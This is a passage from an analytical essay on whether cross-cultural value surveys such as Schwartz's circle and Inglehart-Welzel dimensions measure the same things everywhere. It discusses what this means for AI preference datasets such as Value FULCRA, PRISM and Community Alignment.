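These results suggest how training a chatbot on people's moral ratings could go wrong, though nobody in the studies rated a chatbot's answers. Suppose a user complains about a neighbour's loud music. One reply politely explains how to steal the neighbour's speaker. The other recommends talking to him but is full of obscenities. If a developer asks raters which reply is more "immoral", Canadians and Australians will probably choose the first, since 83% of the students from those countries called stealing immoral and only 16% said so of loud swearing. A rater from Beijing who is asked which is more *bu daode* might well choose the second, since the figures there were 56% for stealing and 75% for swearing. She may still think the advice to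 steal is worse and call it illegal. A model trained on her answers as judgements of morality would learn to avoid swearing more than advice on stealing.

The developer could ask her separately whether each reply is harmful, rude or illegal, or ask which reply she prefers, as in ordinary preference learning. Adjusting the results for everyone who answers in Chinese would work less well, because the Hong Kong students answered in Chinese about the same word and called stealing immoral (72%) about twice as often as swearing (35%).

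## Surveys of values, and whether rating scales work everywhere

The experiments on *bu daode* were mostly about a single word. Schwartz's theory covers all values, which according to the theory form the same circle everywhere. Most of the evidence comes from people who rated values on a scale. To judge this evidence, we need to know who those people were and whether they used the scale as the researchers intended.

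### How researchers test the circle

In Schwartz's original survey, people read a list of values, such as "pleasure (gratification of desires)", and rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives. A later version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, uses descriptions of people instead, such as "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him", and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

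Researchers then calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate across respondents. Multidimensional scaling turns these correlations into a map that places values close together if their ratings tend to rise and fall together. The theory predicts the order of the values around the map. The technique doesn't guarantee that benevolence will land next to universalism, or power far from both, so the prediction could fail.

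For the 1992 version of the theory, Schwartz used samples from 20 countries, mainly schoolteachers and university students. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (Schwartz, 2017), he wrote that the current order of the values came from studies in nearly 100 cultural contexts that used different lists and methods. *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* puts the total at more than 100 countries. Psychologists have tested few theories so widely. But each country counts once in these totals, whether researchers sampled students in the capital or farmers who had never seen a questionnaire.

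Distances on the map are relative. People who rate achievement highly might also rate benevolence slightly above average, and the two values could still be on opposite sides if most other pairs correlate more strongly. When researchers compare people's priorities, they usually subtract each person's average rating first, because some people call everything important. Each person's scores then add up to zero, so a high score for one value has to be balanced by lower scores for others. If $k$ values vary equally, the average correlation between them becomes

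$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

or about −0.11 for ten values. Some opposition between values is therefore just arithmetic. The theory's real prediction is about which values oppose which.

The map is also based on differences between people, whereas the theory is about conflicts within a person. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though any typist who speeds up will make more. *If Gordon Allport was right* similarly argues that the traits found by factor analysis of personality questionnaires describe an abstract average person, not individuals. A country's ratings could produce the circle even if many people there felt no conflict between tradition and self-direction.

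The ratings are still useful for prediction. *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* notes that people's values have been found to predict their attitudes and behaviour. Harris judged outsider categories by what they predict, so a follower of his would count this finding in the ratings' favour.

### Whether the same questions measure the same thing

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Psychologists usually test for this by treating each answer as partly a product of an underlying value. For item $i$ in country $g$,

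$$x_{ig} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a person's answer, $\xi$ is how important the value is to her, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affected the answer. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises as the value becomes more important to her. The intercept $\tau$ is the item's starting level in that country.

The item "Obeying all the laws is important to her" is meant to measure conformity to rules. Suppose people in one country associate the law with corrupt police. They might answer half a point lower than equally rule-abiding people elsewhere, which lowers $\tau$. A researcher who compared the countries' averages would then conclude that people there care less about rules.

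Invariance has three levels. At the configural level, the same items go with the same values in every country. The metric level also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how values relate to other things, such as age. Only the scalar level, which also requires equal intercepts, lets them compare country averages.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reviews how Schwartz's questionnaires have performed. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version, in which researchers could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. Those seven reached the metric level but not the scalar level, so ranking European countries by their average scores may not be meaningful. With a 40-item version, every value except stimulation reached the scalar level in a comparison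 of Poland and Germany.

Schwartz and his colleagues then divided the circle into 19 narrower values and wrote a 57-item questionnaire for them. For example, they separated tradition from humility, and conformity to rules from the wish not to upset people. In eight countries, all 19 values reached the metric level and ten reached the scalar level. Cieciuch and colleagues, who included Schwartz, reanalysed the same answers with a more lenient test, which all 19 values passed. This test allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries, as long as the differences average zero and have a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, for instance, about 95% of the differences would be smaller than 0.2.

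So whether nine of the values can be compared across these countries depends on how much difference a researcher will tolerate. The lenient test is reasonable, since no two translations are likely to work exactly alike, and simulations suggest differences this small do little harm. But the 3,011 participants were volunteers from Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Most were women, and in six of the eight countries their average age was under 30. None came from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia. Cieciuch and colleagues call for a further test on population data.

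The least-studied people are those with little schooling, especially in the countryside of poor countries. Some evidence suggests that the circle fits them less well. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites research that found Schwartz's model harder to replicate in less developed societies. Schwartz's original survey had itself failed to produce the expected pattern in some samples from sub-Saharan Africa and from rural areas elsewhere. In 2001 he and several colleagues reported that the more concrete portrait questionnaire did produce roughly the expected circle in South Africa and among Ugandan girls of 13 and 14. The first survey's abstract wording therefore probably caused at least part of the failure.

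Invariance tests check only the items on the questionnaire. If people in some country cared deeply about a value that no item mentioned, every item could still pass.

### Starting from the dictionary

Some psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by taking their list of values from a dictionary instead of a theory. *From Affect to Values* explains that they assume people are more likely to have words for what matters to them. They collect every word that could name a value, remove synonyms and rare words, ask people to rate the rest as guiding principles, and see which ratings correlate. Psychologists had already used the same method to identify the main dimensions of personality.

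In 2002 Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik studied value words in Estonian. They cut an initial list of 560 words to 78 and had 294 people rate those. In 2016 the Dutch psychologist Boele de Raad and his colleagues compared lists of value words from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. Using 139 words that the three lists shared, they found five broad groups: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation.

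All four countries are European and have long shared Christianity and translated one another's books, so similar results in Dutch and Spanish are weak evidence of what a dictionary of Tongan or Mongolian would produce. The method also shares a weakness that philosophers found in arguments from missing words, which is that people can care about something without having a single noun for it. Researchers still have to decide which words name values and which of two near-synonyms to drop.

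De Raad and his colleagues thought their method showed what Schwartz had overemphasised, such as security, and what he had left out or given too little room, such as aesthetic values. Schwartz replied that the surprising result was the near absence of security from their groups. The only word directly about security came 43rd in a group about competence and self-realisation. He thought the dictionary method had missed something important, since people put security above other goals when they feel even moderately threatened.

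Schwartz conceded that his survey had only one item about beauty, "a world of beauty", which he counted under universalism. But he had asked researchers in 20 countries to add any missing values, and none of them mentioned aesthetics. He concluded that the pursuit of beauty does not seem to motivate many people. This is weak evidence, because he asked researchers, not respondents. Fratto's examples suggest another explanation. The Tikopia man who enjoys his beautiful headrest also uses it to protect the sacredness of his head. If people mostly care about beauty as part of something else, they might care about it a lot and still not list it as a separate value.

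### Schwartz's defence of the circle

Schwartz's main reply was that De Raad and his colleagues had misunderstood the theory when they called it a fixed framework that could not capture what was specific to a culture. He answered that it was always meant to describe how values relate to each other, not to list value terms, and that researchers can divide its circle of values into four, ten or 19 parts as needed. People in different cultures may name different points on the circle or make finer distinctions in some parts of it, but any value they name should have a place there.

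This makes the theory more flexible, but it weakens the case for using the ten values as labels. Developers who sort texts or preferences under Schwartz's ten headings are using the part of the theory that he treats as a matter of convenience. That treatment also fits poorly with his statement elsewhere that the list is meant to include every core value that cultures recognise.

Schwartz also argued that the dictionary method does not solve the problem it was meant to solve. To compare three countries, De Raad and his colleagues had to drop the words that the countries did not share, which removed most of what was distinctive about each vocabulary. In a second, larger analysis, they had identified 15 values as particular to one language. For five of these, no final group accounted for half of the variation in people's ratings. Adding more languages would leave still less in common. Schwartz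 concluded that comparing cultures requires adding outsider categories to insider ones. That seems right, though readers of a dictionary study can at least see what was discarded, which a fixed questionnaire would never have collected.

He was less convincing when he compared their results with other rankings of countries. The three countries ranked in the same order on virtue as on one of his own cultural dimensions, and in the same order on pleasure as on another, which he said increased confidence in those two groups. He doubted the other three groups because their orders did not match. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so any one comparison has a one-in-six chance of matching by luck, and at least two of five would match by luck about one time in five.

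De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, responded to each of Schwartz's points, focusing on how well the two approaches cover values. Schwartz's main reply does not settle that question, because even if every value has a place on the circle, a questionnaire with no item about honour will not measure how much people care about it.

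### What would count against the circle

The technique gives every item a place on the map, so finding a place for a new value is little evidence for the theory. A better test is to ask people who know the theory, before collecting ratings, to predict where each local value will go. If they predicted that thrift would be near security but people's ratings put it beside stimulation, that would count against the theory. So would a group of values that needed a third dimension because its ratings were unrelated to everything on the circle.

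The most damaging result for the circle would be a society where supposedly opposite values went together. The circle places achievement opposite benevolence, for example, but where a successful person is expected to pay for her cousins' schooling, people might want success for their relatives' sake. If the two values rose and fell together there, even when measured with different questions, the circle would have the wrong order for that society.

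The dictionary studies give mixed results. Ingwer Borg, Henrik Dobewall and Aavik found Schwartz's circle in ratings from a questionnaire based on the Estonian word list. This supports his theory more strongly than another study with his own items would, because nobody had chosen the words to fit it. When De Raad and his colleagues divided their results more finely, six of the seven groups resembled Schwartz's power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. But the circles they had drawn earlier from Dutch and Spanish words differed from Schwartz's.

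Schwartz says that the sources of such differences deserve study, and suggests some possible ones. The choice of items may shift the order slightly. The values may also lie on a sphere, so that the circle looks different from different angles. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers use them only after a failed prediction, they could explain away almost any order. The theory would be firmer if researchers specified in advance how far a value can move before the theory is wrong.

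### A personality questionnaire in the Bolivian Amazon

Personality research shows that a structure found in many countries may not hold among people unlike the usual participants. The five-factor model, or Big Five, sorts personality into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists had found these factors in more than 50 societies, but mostly among urban students. This research did not test values, so Schwartz's circle could still hold where the five factors do not.

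In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in lowland Bolivia. About a quarter of Tsimane adults can read. The researchers, who had worked there for a decade, translated the items into Tsimane, had another translator translate them back into Spanish, and discussed the differences until they had a workable version. Tsimane has no word for "art", so "few artistic interests" became "someone who does not like to play music, sing, tell stories, or draw". The researchers dropped "has an active imagination" because they found no phrase that people understood consistently.

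A Tsimane interviewer read the remaining 43 items aloud to 632 adults. He first taught each person to use a five-point scale with drawings of a human figure, from just the legs at 1 to the whole body at 5. Everyone passed a comprehension test.

The five factors did not appear. Answers to items that were supposed to measure the same trait often correlated poorly, especially for neuroticism. When Gurven and colleagues grouped the items by how answers correlated, without assuming five factors, only the first two groups were clear. They call the first prosociality, which combines sociability with kindness and trust, and the second industriousness, which is about hard work. They suggest that these groups reflect what matters when families share food and labour.

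They then looked for faults in the method that might explain the result. They compared the Tsimane groupings with those of American students on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.90 is the usual standard for a good one:

| Tsimane answers used | Average match with American students |
|---|---|
| All self-ratings | 0.62 |
| People with some schooling | 0.58 |
| People with no schooling | 0.63 |
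| Spanish speakers | 0.56 |
| People who speak no Spanish | 0.60 |
| Corrected for a habit of agreeing | 0.60 |
| Without items worded against the trait | 0.76 |
| Husbands' and wives' ratings of each other | 0.56 |

People with some schooling did not match the Americans any better than those without, which suggests that unfamiliarity with questionnaires did not cause the failure. This evidence is limited because the sample averaged only 1.2 years of school. Items worded against the trait, such as "is shy" for extraversion, caused some of the mismatch. Leaving them out improved the match, but not nearly enough.

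Some items also meant something different to the respondents. American psychologists treat "is reserved" as a sign of low extraversion, but among the Tsimane it correlated with being talkative. Gurven and colleagues think people took it to mean "doesn't boast", which the Tsimane admire in someone who speaks well in public. The translation was careful and respondents probably understood the sentence, but they did not associate it with the same trait.

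Two of the same researchers, Gurven and Christopher von Rueden, later worked with van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018) on *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*. They looked for one broad factor behind all the traits and found one that agreed with ratings of how socially engaged people were, which they see as a human universal. The Tsimane therefore count as an exception to a universal five-factor structure but as support for a single universal factor. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that all five factors appear only in sufficiently complex societies. Similarly, Schwartz's circle might hold as a broad contrast between a few kinds of values in places where the ten separate values do not.

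### When people don't use the scale

Most Tsimane participants had been interviewed before, and they had a patient tutor. Researchers elsewhere have found that people may not use a scale at all, even after careful explanation.

Scott, Gharai and colleagues (2019), in *Yes, no, maybe so*, tested a survey about respectful treatment in pregnancy and childbirth with rural women in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. They asked each question, recorded the answer, and then asked the woman what she had meant. For the questions about agreement, they tried 14 scales, with numbers, colours, stars, words and smiley faces. None of the first 12 women could understand the scales, and the researchers removed those questions.

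One woman, asked whether she agreed that staff had done everything they could to control her pain, pointed to the saddest face. She explained that the staff had been kind and that her own face had looked like that because she was in pain. Another agreed only "a little bit" that staff had explained her test results. They had explained them, but she was unhappy to learn that the cord was around her baby's neck. Without the follow-up questions, both answers would have gone into the data as criticism of the staff.

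The women could make graded judgements when the questions were more concrete. When the researchers asked whether the washrooms were very clean, somewhat clean or very dirty, women seemed willing to choose the middle answer. But they found it strange to be asked how strongly they agreed with somebody else's sentence.

*Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* (Luetke Lanfer, Reifegerste and Kargbo, 2021) describes a handwashing survey of 233 villagers in rural Sierra Leone, four fifths of whom had no formal education. The researchers drew the rating scale as a staircase, which had worked better than an alternative in a pilot. Many people used it for a few questions and then said only "yes" or "no". Others chose only the ends, alternated between four and five, or pointed to a step while giving an explanation that contradicted it. Negative statements confused respondents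 most. Open questions took longer, but people seemed more at ease with them and gave useful answers.

Luetke Lanfer and colleagues suggest that illiteracy, unfamiliarity with scales and a collective outlook may all have contributed, but their study could not separate these causes. People who point at random weaken all the correlations, so the circle disappears from the map of values. People who agree with everything make all the values seem to go together. A researcher could mistake either result for evidence that the society's values have a different structure.

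Good statistical results don't rule out problems with how people understand a rating scale. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*, asked women in rural Nepal to agree or disagree with reasons for what they did, such as doing chores because they found them valuable or because they would get into trouble otherwise. In seven interviews, women explained how they had reached their answers. They mostly understood the questions but struggled with the four-point scale, and some items were ambiguous. The researchers revised the questionnaire, and the statistical model fitted well in a new sample of 509 women. But they note that statistics can show whether answers form the expected pattern, not what the women had in mind.

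In the first survey, of 511 women, those who agreed more with reasons that came from outside pressure also agreed more with reasons that came from themselves (a correlation of 0.64). Gram and colleagues suspect that some women had come to accept their oppression as their own choice. A habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out could also produce this correlation. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the women's values or from how they responded to the scale.

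### Telling an unfamiliar scale from a different value

The interviews in Madhya Pradesh also revealed differences that a better scale would not remove. Women often said "yes" when asked whether staff had sought their consent, then described examinations nobody had asked them about. They felt they had given permission by coming to the hospital. Some questions failed because of difficult Hindi words, which the researchers could replace. But many of the women found it strange to be involved in medical decisions, whatever the wording. They might still value a say in their care. One explained that it was her first birth, so she had assumed this was how things were done.

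Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) used choices instead of ratings in *Generalizability is not optional*, and tested several ways their method might have misled them. They were studying a well-established finding that people give up more for those they feel close to. Nearly all earlier participants had been Americans, university students or both. Tiokhin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia.

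Each participant ranked the 20 people outside the household to whom they felt closest. For the first, second, fifth, tenth and twentieth person, the participant made six choices between keeping an amount and giving that person a fixed amount. Americans and Indonesians chose between sums of money, and Bangladeshis between quantities of rice. Participants put the ticket for their preferred option into a lottery bucket behind a screen, and the researchers paid out one ticket at random.

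The American students gave less to people further down their lists. On the researchers' measure, generosity fell by about 0.3 between the first and the twentieth person, from about 0.7. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, closeness made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for need and family relatedness. In all three places, people gave more to those needier than themselves.

The villagers' choices could easily look like confusion. Someone who gives up 50 to help a friend should also give up 40, but every Indonesian who gave anything broke this pattern at least once, as did 80% of the Bangladeshis who gave anything. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore checked whether the task had worked:

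- If the choices had been random, they would not have followed need, but they did.
- If people had misunderstood the ranking, it would not have matched a second measure of closeness or how closely people were related, but it matched both.
- In Bangladesh, people who chose inconsistently showed no less effect of closeness than those who chose consistently.
- Most Americans mentioned relationships when they explained their choices, compared with 45% of Indonesians and 15% of Bangladeshis, while most people in all three places mentioned need.

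Together these checks make a failure of method an unlikely explanation. If a group's ratings on a value scale look odd, a developer could similarly check whether they still predict something they should, and whether people's own explanations match their scores. Gurven and colleagues found partial support of this kind among the Tsimane, whose answers fitted how shy or cheerful they seemed to the interviewer, though not in a way that separated the five traits.

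The checks don't show what caused the difference. American students differ from Bangladeshi villagers in wealth, age and schooling as well as culture. Most of the Bangladeshis (160 of 200) gave nothing to anyone, although the results were similar without them. In interviews, Bangladeshi villagers said that giving to someone who is not in need is frowned upon as a way of showing superiority. A man who kept the rice may therefore have been trying not to slight his friend, in which case the label "selfish" would be wrong. But the recipients never learned who had given, so this explains his choice only if he followed the custom even when nobody could see him. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest asking some participants to decide by their duties to the other person and others by their personal feelings, to see whether closeness then matters more.

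## Preference datasets and training methods that use fixed value dimensions

A researcher who doubts the label "selfish" can ask the Bangladeshi villager why he kept the rice. Once a developer has trained a chatbot on such labels, it is too late to ask, and the labels affect the answers users get. A badly fitting list of values therefore matters more when developers rely on it more heavily in training. Some researchers choose a named value and steer a model towards it. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, instead record which answers people preferred, without defining the possible reasons in advance.

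### Steering a model towards a named value

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, objected that AI developers defined good behaviour by lists of risks, such as insults and breaches of privacy, which cover only risks someone has already thought of. They proposed instead to score every answer on each of Schwartz's ten values. They chose his theory because researchers use it widely and because Schwartz holds that people in all cultures recognise the ten values and differ only in how much weight they give each.

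Their dataset contains 5,000 answers that language models gave to 2,500 questions, most of which people had written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 marked whether each answer supported (+1), opposed (−1) or had no clear connection with (0) each of 58 specific items, which the researchers grouped into the ten values. It did this five times under different instructions, and the researchers used the majority label. When the five labels disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision.

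One question was how much hitmen cost. An answer pointing out that hiring one is illegal got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that quoted prices got −1 for conformity and security, but +1 for achievement. The achievement score was presumably for completing the task, though Schwartz defines achievement as success by social standards.

Yao and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the ten labels, and the best was right 83% of the time. Its accuracy was 94% on stimulation and 63% on benevolence. But answers to questions like these rarely relate to stimulation, so a model could score well on that label by nearly always predicting 0.

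They only outlined the final step, tuning a chatbot until the numbers for its answers come close to a target. The target could come from experts, one user's questionnaire, or a national survey, for which they suggest the European Social Survey. That survey is a poor choice because its country averages may not be comparable. Chatbots tuned to "Polish" and "Portuguese" targets might differ only because Poles and Portuguese answer the questionnaire differently.

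Kim and colleagues use 32 named values from Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory, a list of duties and a list of rights. They mostly leave the model unchanged and instruct it, before the user's question, to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects security, for example.

The experiment tested ten models on 500 questions. Many values moved up and down as instructed, but conformity hardly moved in either direction. When the instruction named two similar values, the effects were roughly additive. When it named two opposed values, the models tended to follow one part of the instruction at the expense of the other. Schwartz's theory predicts such conflicts in people, although the models' training data probably included descriptions of the theory.

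The result was also hard to measure. When several models rated how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a Schwartz value, 48% of the texts were rated as supporting the value by one model and opposing it by another. Ranking the texts against each other, as Kim and colleagues do, reduced this share to 29%.

Their best evidence that the labels capture something is that value profiles helped models predict poll answers. They used 5% of a set of opinion-poll data to build profiles for 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as party, race and religion, and then asked three models to predict each group's most common answers. The models were two to five percentage points more accurate when given a group's profile instead of just its name. Harris would count that in the list's favour, but the gain is small and comes from a single country.

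### Training on survey ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, retrained models on a value survey. They compiled 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values. For example, a statement about setting high standards and working hard to meet them expressed achievement. They had each model rate the statements from 1 to 6, then trained a copy of the model on those ratings, with the ratings for one chosen value all changed to 1. The copy learned to call security unimportant, for example, while its answers about the other nine values changed little.

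Schwartz's theory instead predicts that someone who cares less about security will tend to care more about the values opposite it, such as stimulation. This method uses his ten labels but ignores the circle in which he arranged them.

To test whether the training affected more than survey answers, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a person who has just got out of debt refuses a large loan to a struggling friend. The post is labelled "security", on the assumption that anyone who cares less about security is more likely to blame the person who refused. A copy of the model trained to rate security low should therefore become more likely to blame that person. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and two people who checked a sample found most of them reasonable.

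Nie and colleagues measured how much probability moved towards the expected verdict, with half credit for a neutral one. The average shift across the seven values with enough posts was 5 points for Falcon3 7B, 11 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, all small models that anyone can download. Conformity was the clear exception. All three models learned to rate it low, but their verdicts then moved slightly in the wrong direction.

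The wording of the statements explains at least part of this. Three quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values more often contained words such as "choose" and "pursue". Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe things a person actively does. The verdicts then moved in the expected direction in all three models, by 2 to 4 points. Rewriting the universalism statements in terms of restraint had the opposite effect. Qwen3's verdicts, which had moved 15 points in the expected direction, moved 12 points the other way after the rewrite.

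So a model trained on "conformity" learns whatever the statements about conformity describe. The original wording was arguably more faithful to the theory, since Schwartz defines conformity as restraining impulses that might upset others. But people can also conform by actively meeting an obligation, as the Tongan villagers did when they put rehearsing a dance for the aristocracy ahead of every other task. A developer has to choose between the two descriptions, and the name of the value doesn't help.

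### PRISM: ratings without a definition of "good"

The earlier example about the South African president comes from PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. They gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

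The researchers used a fixed list made up mainly of qualities an answer can have, such as being factual, well written, helpful or creative. Before they began, participants rated how important each quality was. After each conversation, they rated their favorite answer on the same qualities, then rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. One item was alignment with values, but the list didn't specify which values.

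Almost all participants wanted facts, fluency and helpfulness, and their average importance ratings for these were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Value alignment averaged only 54, and participants disagreed widely about it. Their ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for particular choices. Kirk and colleagues think that the topics, the models or the design of the task may have caused this. But the weak relationship is also a reason for caution about setting a chatbot's target from a questionnaire, as Yao and colleagues suggest doing.

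Participants could mark a quality as irrelevant to a conversation, and 332 of them used a free-text box in the opening survey to add something of their own. Participants also described their values in their own words, often mentioning honesty, hard work and empathy. Honesty and hard work are among the morals for which the coders of the 60 societies had no column.

PRISM covers 75 countries, but everyone wrote in English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants could describe a better answer in their comments, but they could rate only the answers the models wrote.

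### Community Alignment: the survey behind the dataset

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much this limits what a model can learn. Their study consists of the survey of 15,000 people described at the start, a test of 21 language models, and the Community Alignment dataset.

The survey included 3,000 adults in each of the five countries, representative of their country in age, gender, education and region. Participants read the requests and answers in their own language, except for half of the Indian participants, who read them in English. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, wrote the answers. For 70% of the 60 requests, the labelled answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. On one dimension, self-expressive answers scored 1 and survival-oriented answers scored 0. On the other, secular-rational answers scored 1 and traditional answers scored 0.

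Zhang and colleagues say that these dimensions do not cover all human values. They used them to establish what they call a "strong negative result", for which a crude list is enough. If a model cannot learn even the broadest and best-known differences in values from the usual datasets, it is unlikely to learn finer ones.

The researchers also looked for values that the list might miss. In a pilot, about 200 people in each country judged sets of answers and could describe a better one if they liked none of them. The participants then wrote their own ideal answers to four more requests. The researchers coded each of these as fitting one of four dimensions chosen in advance or as expressing something else, and concluded that the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out. Few projects of this kind include a real check like this. But the coders already had the four dimensions in mind, and the account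 of the pilot doesn't give the number of answers that fitted none of them.

In the main survey, people within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday ones, such as help with a headline or a wedding toast. Inglehart and Welzel built their dimensions to explain differences between countries, but the dimensions did not do so for people's choices of chatbot answers in this survey.

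The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. These made up 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues left them out because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it would have given people two answers at one end of the scale and only one at the other. When they did include these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

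But the exclusion leaves few choices per person. Each participant saw about 14 requests, roughly seven on each of the two dimensions. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three scored choices left per dimension. With three choices, someone who picked at random among the labelled answers would land in the top or bottom quarter of the scale about 30% of the time. Some of the variety within each country is therefore probably due to chance.

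### What the models wrote

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was more or less secular-rational than the balanced answer, and whether it was more or less self-expressive. GPT-4o judged nearly all the models to be both secular-rational and self-expressive in English. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones.

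The best-known result is that the models' English replies matched only 41% of human preferences. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. So the figure isn't the share of choices the models would have satisfied, and it counts a person more secular-rational than every model as matched. It also excludes cases where people preferred the default, a typical model reply. People probably liked such replies more than the 41% suggests, although some may have chosen them for their tone.

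Raters usually see sets of four answers, so the results for these sets matter more for training. Developers normally produce such a set by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of the sets produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked each model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

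The request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" shows the difference. In four runs, GPT-4o began every reply with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked it for diverse values, one reply suggested talking through the task, another warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. These replies differ in how they treat work and rest, which has little to do with traditional versus secular-rational values. So the instruction can produce differences that the two dimensions don't describe.

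Zhang and colleagues next tuned models towards each pole, using PRISM's requests and GPT-4o's choices. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimization. Each figure shows how often the judge found the tuned model's answers closer to the intended value than the original model's. A figure of 50% means the training had no effect.

| Intended value | Trained on PRISM's original answers | Trained on answers written to be diverse |
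|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for diverse answers generally worked better than using PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models. The diverse answers did better with both sizes of Llama and all the training methods, with one exception. When the smaller model was only shown ten examples of survival-oriented choices, diverse answers worked worse (43%) than PRISM's (49%).

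Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this positive result is weaker than the negative one. Failure to learn two broad dimensions is enough to show that a dataset is too narrow, but a dataset from which both can be learned may still not cover everything else people care about.

### Where the two dimensions enter the dataset

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters followed their own opinions rather than a rubric. They saw four answers to each message. For the opening message, three answers were written to be diverse and one was a default. For later messages, all four were written to be diverse.

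The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions shape the survey and the evaluation of the models, but the instruction used to generate the dataset's answers doesn't mention any values. The dimensions still had a faint influence on which topics the dataset covers. Zhang and colleagues chose the topics of the ready-made requests partly by which kinds of request had divided people most in the survey, where the labelled answers varied along those dimensions. Topics that divide people in other ways were less likely to be included, though raters also wrote their own requests.

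Without a list of values, what counted as diverse depended on Llama 3.3. The model wrote four answers that differed in ways it had learned to associate with values. Nobody can inspect those associations the way they can inspect Schwartz's ten headings, and they may be just as culturally specific.

Raters also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons, which makes the dataset unusually useful for learning what a label leaves out. But they all had to write in English so that the company managing them could check the explanations. A Hindi speaker thinking of a particular Hindi word had to find an English one, and the experiments on *bu daode* suggest that this can change a lot.

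### Two raters with the same score

Suppose two raters, Meera and Paulo, always pick the answer labelled "traditional". All the traditional answers they have seen appeal to family duty and mention God, while the alternatives do neither. Meera picks them for the appeal to family duty and Paulo for the mention of God, but both have an average score of 0.

Next they see a new pair, in which Answer K explains what the user owes his parents without mentioning religion, and Answer G suggests praying about the problem without mentioning the family. GPT-4o's instructions define traditional values by both religion and parent-child ties, so both answers would again score 0.

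Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model described earlier, the chance that a rater picks K over G depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r(K) - r(G)$. If $r$ depends only on the value label, K and G have the same score however much weight the label gets, so the model predicts that Meera and Paulo will each choose K 50% of the time. In the tuning experiments, GPT-4o could declare a tie in such a case, and a random draw then decided which answer counted as preferred.

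Suppose instead that the model scores the two features separately:

$$r(y) = a \cdot \text{kin}(y) + b \cdot \text{God}(y)$$

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not. Meera's weights are $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so K scores 2 points higher and the model predicts she will choose it 88% of the time. Paulo's weights are $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, so K scores 2 points lower and the model predicts he will choose it 12% of the time.

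Besides separate features, the developer needs to know which rater made each choice, which both PRISM and Community Alignment record. If the developer pooled the two raters, Meera's and Paulo's choices would cancel out, and a single set of weights would predict 50% again.

It might seem that a reward model without named values would avoid the problem, since it reads the whole text of each answer. But in all the earlier pairs, the traditional answer had both features and its rival had neither. The gap between them was always $a + b$, so the choices can reveal only the sum of the two weights. Say that Meera's choices imply a sum of 2. Three very different sets of weights then fit her past choices equally well:

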